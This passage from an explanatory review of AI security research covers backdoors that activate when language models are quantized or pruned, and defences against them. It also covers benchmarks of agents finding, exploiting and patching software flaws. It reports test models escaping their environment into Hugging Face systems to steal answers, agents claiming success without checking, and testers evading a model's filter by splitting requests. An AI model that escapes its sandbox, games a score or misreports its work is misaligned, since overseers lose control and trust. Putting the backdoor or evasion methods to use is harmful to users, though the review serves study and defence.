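An attacker can also hide behaviours other than insecure code this way. In the 2025 paper, Egashira and colleagues also attacked four small chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. The altered models complied with at most 14.7% of such requests at full precision, and with 75% to 93.7% after 4-bit compression. Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025), which He did not co-author, that pruning can also trigger hidden behaviour. Pruning shrinks a model by deleting its less important weights. They put the harmful behaviour in weights that pruning usually keeps and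 masked it with weights that pruning usually deletes. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) combines compression with the first route. The attacker distributes only a small add-on for a trustworthy model and does not know how the victim will compress it.

### Defences against the compression attacks

The most direct defence is to run security tests on the compressed model. Egashira and colleagues recommended this to users and asked model-sharing sites to do it too, noting in 2024 that popular sites did not. However, a test that covers only common types of flaw could miss a rare one planted by an attacker.

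Another defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before compressing them. The noise pushes some weights into a neighbouring rounding range, so the compressed model is no longer the one the attacker prepared. On Phi-2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the compressed model's security rate from 18.5% to 97.5% and slightly improved its HumanEval score. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.0001 raised the security rate only to 32.6%. Increasing it to 0.01 raised the rate to 98.8%, but the model solved only 13.8% of the HumanEval problems.

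The right amount of noise differs between models. In the 2025 experiments, 0.001 suited Qwen2.5-3B, while Llama 3.1 8B needed only 0.0001 and began to deteriorate at 0.001. The researchers found these levels by trying several and checking whether the security rate recovered, but a real defender may not know which behaviour to check. *ReQOR* (2026), which proposes a different repair, assumes a defender who does not know whether the model is compromised or what the hidden behaviour would be, and who must choose all settings without seeing whether they stop an attack. Such a defender could add as much noise as the model tolerates without losing benchmark performance. That rule would have worked on Phi-2, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, though neither paper tested it.

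*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes another repair, which adds and subtracts differences between sets of weights. Model developers might also reduce the risk by keeping weights small during training. Small weights have narrower rounding ranges, so an attacker has less room to alter them, and the attack produced a smaller contrast on StarCoder-1B than on Phi-2, whose weights are larger. The 2024 study did not test this defense by training a model with smaller weights.

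### How likely the attacks are in practice

The attacker first has to persuade people to use the model or plugin. This is an obstacle because most programmers choose models from well-known companies, and people who use a model only through a company's service never compress a file. It is less of an obstacle on sharing sites, where strangers publish modified versions of well-known models and a high benchmark score attracts downloads. Egashira and colleagues report that by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 models compressed with the GGUF methods they attacked.

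*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) lists four conditions for a successful compression attack: security testing happens at full precision, users compress the model afterwards, ordinary quality scores stay acceptable, and the bad behaviour looks like a natural limitation of the model. Insecure code meets the last condition unusually well. Models write vulnerable code even when nobody has tampered with them, so a programmer who finds a planted flaw has little reason to suspect an attacker.

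The evidence so far comes from laboratory experiments, mostly on small models. The 2024 quantization study left out models with 70 billion parameters for lack of computing power, and the largest model in the 2025 follow-up had 8 billion. The rounding principle applies to models of any size, but that does not show how well the attack would work on today's strongest open models.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They describe supply-chain compromises, in which someone manipulates an AI component before deployment, and tampering, in which someone interferes with a system's development to change how it later behaves. They write that nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice, and that researchers disagree about whether security measures will be enough to prevent it. He's papers settle part of the feasibility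 question by showing that a hidden change to a model can survive ordinary testing, but they don't show that an attacker could get such a model into wide use.

### Use in standards and risk frameworks

NIST cites *Exploiting LLM Quantization* in a passage on compressed models and advises organizations that deploy them to monitor their behaviour continuously. It adds that people cannot inspect a model's weights for hidden flaws as they often can with open-source code. Scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks but is not reliable against this one, so NIST suggests treating the model as an untrusted component and limiting the damage its output can do. For a code model, that means reviewing and testing its code as one would a stranger's. The box in the International AI Safety Report covers the same general danger but does not discuss quantization.

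In He's papers the user is the victim, whereas work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually considers a user who modifies a safe model in order to misuse it. Both threats are reasons to test modified versions of a model as well as the released file. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers consider the many variants that may follow a release, including those made by quantization, pruning and backdoor insertion. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models included no tests of modified versions.

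## AI agents that find and exploit vulnerabilities

The first three premises concern flaws in code that a model writes. The fourth concerns agents' growing skill at finding and exploiting flaws in existing software, most of it written by people. This skill is dual-use, meaning it helps both defenders and attackers.

Skill with vulnerabilities consists of four abilities, and an agent can be good at one and poor at another. Suppose an image viewer mishandles pictures with a damaged header. An agent reproduces the flaw by reading a description of it and making a picture (a proof of concept) that crashes the viewer. It discovers the flaw by finding it in the source code without a description. It exploits the flaw by making a picture (an exploit) that lets an attacker run code on the victim's computer. It patches the flaw by changing the viewer so that damaged pictures do no harm and ordinary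 ones still open.

He co-wrote three benchmarks that together cover all four.

### Reproducing known flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg. The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs and records which ones break them. For each vulnerability, the agent receives a short description and the source code from before the fix, typically several hundred thousand lines. The agent must write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can test its attempts on a running copy of the program.

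The researchers run the agent's input on the versions of the program from before and after the fix. Both versions contain sanitizers, checks that crash a program when it misuses memory. The agent succeeds if its input crashes the old version but not the new one, because this shows that the input triggered the flaw that was fixed.

In 2025, the best agents reproduced about a fifth of the benchmark's flaws. Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9%, and GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% of a random sample of 300. The agents Wang and colleagues examined did best on flaws that a very short input could trigger. They succeeded only about 10% of the time when the known trigger was longer than 100 bytes, as it is for almost two-thirds of the benchmark.

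The descriptions are a substantial hint because they usually give the type of flaw and its rough location. Without them, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.4% to 3.5%. The 3.5% includes only cases where the agent found the flaw the researchers were testing for, so an agent that found a different one got no credit.

### Finding new flaws and fixing them

Agents also found zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maintainers. Some of the inputs they wrote for CyberGym also crashed the repaired programs, and 35 crashed the newest versions. Wang and colleagues traced these crashes to nine zero-days, which had been in the software for at least 969 days on average. They then ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects, without describing any vulnerabilities to them, and confirmed another 25, for a total of 34. The work also exposed 18 incomplete fixes for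 past vulnerabilities.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents find and repair flaws, using 920 flaws in 139 projects. In the end-to-end version, the agent receives only the code and the tools to build it. It must find a flaw, write an input that causes a crash, and patch the program to stop the crash without breaking the project's own tests. In an easier version, the agent starts with the crashing input and an error log, and only has to write the patch.

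Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 82.3% of the patch-only tasks but only 19.2% of the end-to-end tasks in an initial set of 615. On the full set, the newer GPT-5.4 succeeded on 87.1% of the patch-only tasks and 65.9% of the end-to-end tasks. Finding flaws was harder than patching them. GPT-5.4 produced a crash in 67.9% of the end-to-end tasks, so it wrote an acceptable patch for nearly every flaw it found.

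The 65.9% pass rate includes fixes for any flaw the agent came across. GPT-5.4's patch also stopped the crash from the original, documented flaw in only 22.2% of tasks. Fixing another real flaw is still useful, but a maintainer could not assume that the agent had found the most dangerous one. Shi and colleagues also found that a small share of patches blocked the crash without repairing its cause, and that some agents claimed success without checking. They recommend that developers review the patches before using them.

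### From a crash to an attack

Many crashes give an attacker nothing useful, and a sanitizer stops a program at errors that might not crash an ordinary build. CyberGym scores are therefore weak evidence of how much damage an agent could do.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures exploitation directly. It has 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to make the target run code that the agent has no right to run. It proves that it succeeded by retrieving a secret string that it can't reach any other way. Another AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the attack used the assigned flaw.

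Modern systems have defences that make flaws harder to exploit. One moves data to random places in memory so that an attacker cannot predict where it will be. With these defences off, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15. When the researchers turned the defences on and repeated the successful tasks, 45 of Mythos Preview's exploits and 21 of GPT-5.5's still worked.

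Standard defences stopped most of the attacks, so the headline figures overstate what these agents could do to a well-configured system. In one case, GPT-5.4 built a working exploit from a flaw that visibly crashed only a developers' test version of V8, but it failed once the defences were back on. Still, browsers and operating systems depend on these defences, and two commercially developed models got past them dozens of times.

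The cost was low. GPT-5.5's attempts cost an estimated $34.55 on average, or about $260 per working exploit, counting failures, on targets with the defences off. Wang and colleagues did not pay human experts to attempt the same tasks, so these costs can't be compared directly with the cost of human work. More time would probably have produced more exploits, at least for Mythos Preview, which was still adding successes when the researchers let it continue for six hours. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour.

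### How quickly the scores rose

The table shows results on both benchmarks, roughly in order of release. Where the source specifies the version of ExploitGym, the scores are for the one with the defences off.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | – |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 1.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | 17.5% |
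| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 13.4%, later 26.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | 39.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 42.4% |

The 83% comes from Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview. *CyberGym*, a page of notes on the system card, lists it beside the scores of earlier Claude models. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports the figures OpenAI published in June for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version meant for authorized security work, along with the later score for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the last four ExploitGym scores and the one for Mythos 5.

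By September 2026, CyberGym had become too easy to show differences between the best models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 drops it for that reason and reports ExploitGym results instead.

Claude Opus 4.6's results show why the abilities need separate tests. It reproduced two-thirds of the flaws in CyberGym but exploited fewer than 2% of those in ExploitGym, even though many of the ExploitGym flaws come from CyberGym. Anyone who judged the danger from the CyberGym score alone would have greatly overestimated it. A few months later they would have underestimated it, because CyberGym scores had barely changed while exploitation had improved quickly.

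Small differences between companies' scores mean little, because the scores depend heavily on the test set-up. GPT-5.5's score in OpenAI's own figures is nearly double its score in the original paper. OpenAI tested Sol and Astra without the usual six-hour limit, though it says this had little effect. Anthropic used a version with 869 tasks and let each model judge whether its own exploits had used the right flaw. The rise in score from Sol to Astra is more reliable, since OpenAI tested both in the same way.

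### Whether discovery is improving as fast

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Ho found a clear jump in exploit writing, but the gains in discovering vulnerabilities remained unclear because most of the benchmarks measure exploit writing and almost none cleanly measures discovery.

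Anthropic's later tests are consistent with this. In one test, Anthropic gave three models fully patched open-source programs, with no clues about where to look. Mythos 5.1 found at least one memory error in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 gained control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. In another test, the models started from known crashes in the Firefox browser, with some of its protections removed. Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98.0% of trials, Mythos 5 in 88.4% and Opus 5 in 52.4%.

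Three nearly identical discovery scores may mean that discovery has stalled, or that the models are close to the test's maximum score. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because CyberGym-E2E had shown large gains in discovery a few models earlier. In November, Anthropic reported better vulnerability discovery in Mythos 5.2 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

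Tests on realistic systems avoid part of the problem, because the agent has to work out for itself how to break in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty category. Some challenges require finding a new vulnerability and others require using a known one, so these figures do not measure discovery on its own either.

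The strongest recent result comes from *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The models attacked a simulated company network that its designers had tried to secure and that had no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. It also reports that no security team was watching the network, a set-up error had given the model a head start, and the testers had switched off its safeguards.

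In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards when the models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems to get the answers (OpenAI, 2026). They used previously unknown vulnerabilities along the way and did not have the source code of the systems they attacked. This accident makes it hard to argue that the ability to exploit vulnerabilities exists only in benchmarks. It also shows that an agent can seek a high score by stealing the solutions.

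### Old flaws in the training data

The flaws in CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E were public before the researchers collected them, so a model's training data may have included information about them. Both groups checked for this by comparing each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ends. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for any of four models, and Shi and colleagues found none for two.

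This offers limited reassurance because few of the flaws were recent. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% (8 of 142) of the newer ones. With so few successes, the test could easily miss a real effect. The test also no longer works for current models such as Mythos 5.1, whose training data runs to June 2026, because the newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025.

Newly found flaws are a better test than old ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another exploitation benchmark built on V8. OpenAI then made a new version from 20 flaws found between June and August 2026, and Astra's score fell to 39.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% with looser limits on the number of steps. Scores on old flaws are clearly a poor guide to success on new ones, although the new version may simply be harder, since it includes official Chrome releases and some of its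 flaws may be impossible to exploit. Astra still scored well above Sol on the new version, and during the test it also found and exploited two zero-days that were not part of it.

### Who gains from the skill

All three benchmark papers describe this work as dual-use. A maintainer can use an exploit to judge how urgent a bug report is or to check that a defence works, but an attacker can use the same exploit to break in. Wang and colleagues write that agents could lower the cost of exploits and the expertise they require, and leave the choice of safeguards to a wider discussion.

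The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) plots CyberGym scores as evidence of rapid progress and describes the resulting policy dilemma: restrictions that hinder attackers also hinder the people who secure software.

Defenders arguably gain more than attackers. They can examine their own code before they release it, and the results from CyberGym-E2E suggest that agents are better at repairing flaws than at finding them. Attackers can no longer use a zero-day once a defender has found and fixed it. The CyberGym researchers reported all the zero-days they found to the maintainers.

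However, a flaw remains exploitable until maintainers fix it and users install the patch. Maintainers had fixed 10 of the 34 zero-days when the CyberGym paper was written. Attackers can also learn from a published patch where the flaw was, and an agent that can turn this information into an exploit within hours leaves users less time to update. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works. Whether attackers or defenders benefit will therefore depend less on the agents than on how quickly organisations can review and install fixes. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

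### Safety filters and restricted access

Most of the scores above come from models with their safety filters off. Filters greatly limit what an ordinary user can do. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, none of its exploit attempts succeeded. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped the agent before it ran any tools. The researchers used their normal instructions and did not try to evade the filters, so they did not test how well the filters would stop a determined attacker.

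AI companies have tried to separate defensive from offensive work. Anthropic lets users of Claude Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks exploit writing. Similarly, it lets Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. This distinction works well for a company's private software but less well for open-source projects like those in CyberGym, whose code anyone can read.

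OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework. At launch, the public version reviewed and patched code but refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, and OpenAI planned to relax this restriction for approved defenders. Anthropic likewise reserves Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations and offers everyone else Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

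These limits can hurt defenders too. Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 to respond to the July break-in because of restrictions on the leading commercial models. The software developer Simon Willison considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

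A filter also can't always recognise an attack. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for known vulnerabilities out of Fable 5.1, and never got a complete one from that model alone. But in four sessions, its testers got a working exploit by asking Fable 5.1 only for pieces that looked harmless or defensive and relying on a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, which would make the added risk small. But Anthropic's policy allows each of the requests the testers made to Fable 5.1 in those sessions, so a stricter filter would also have blocked people doing ordinary defensive work.
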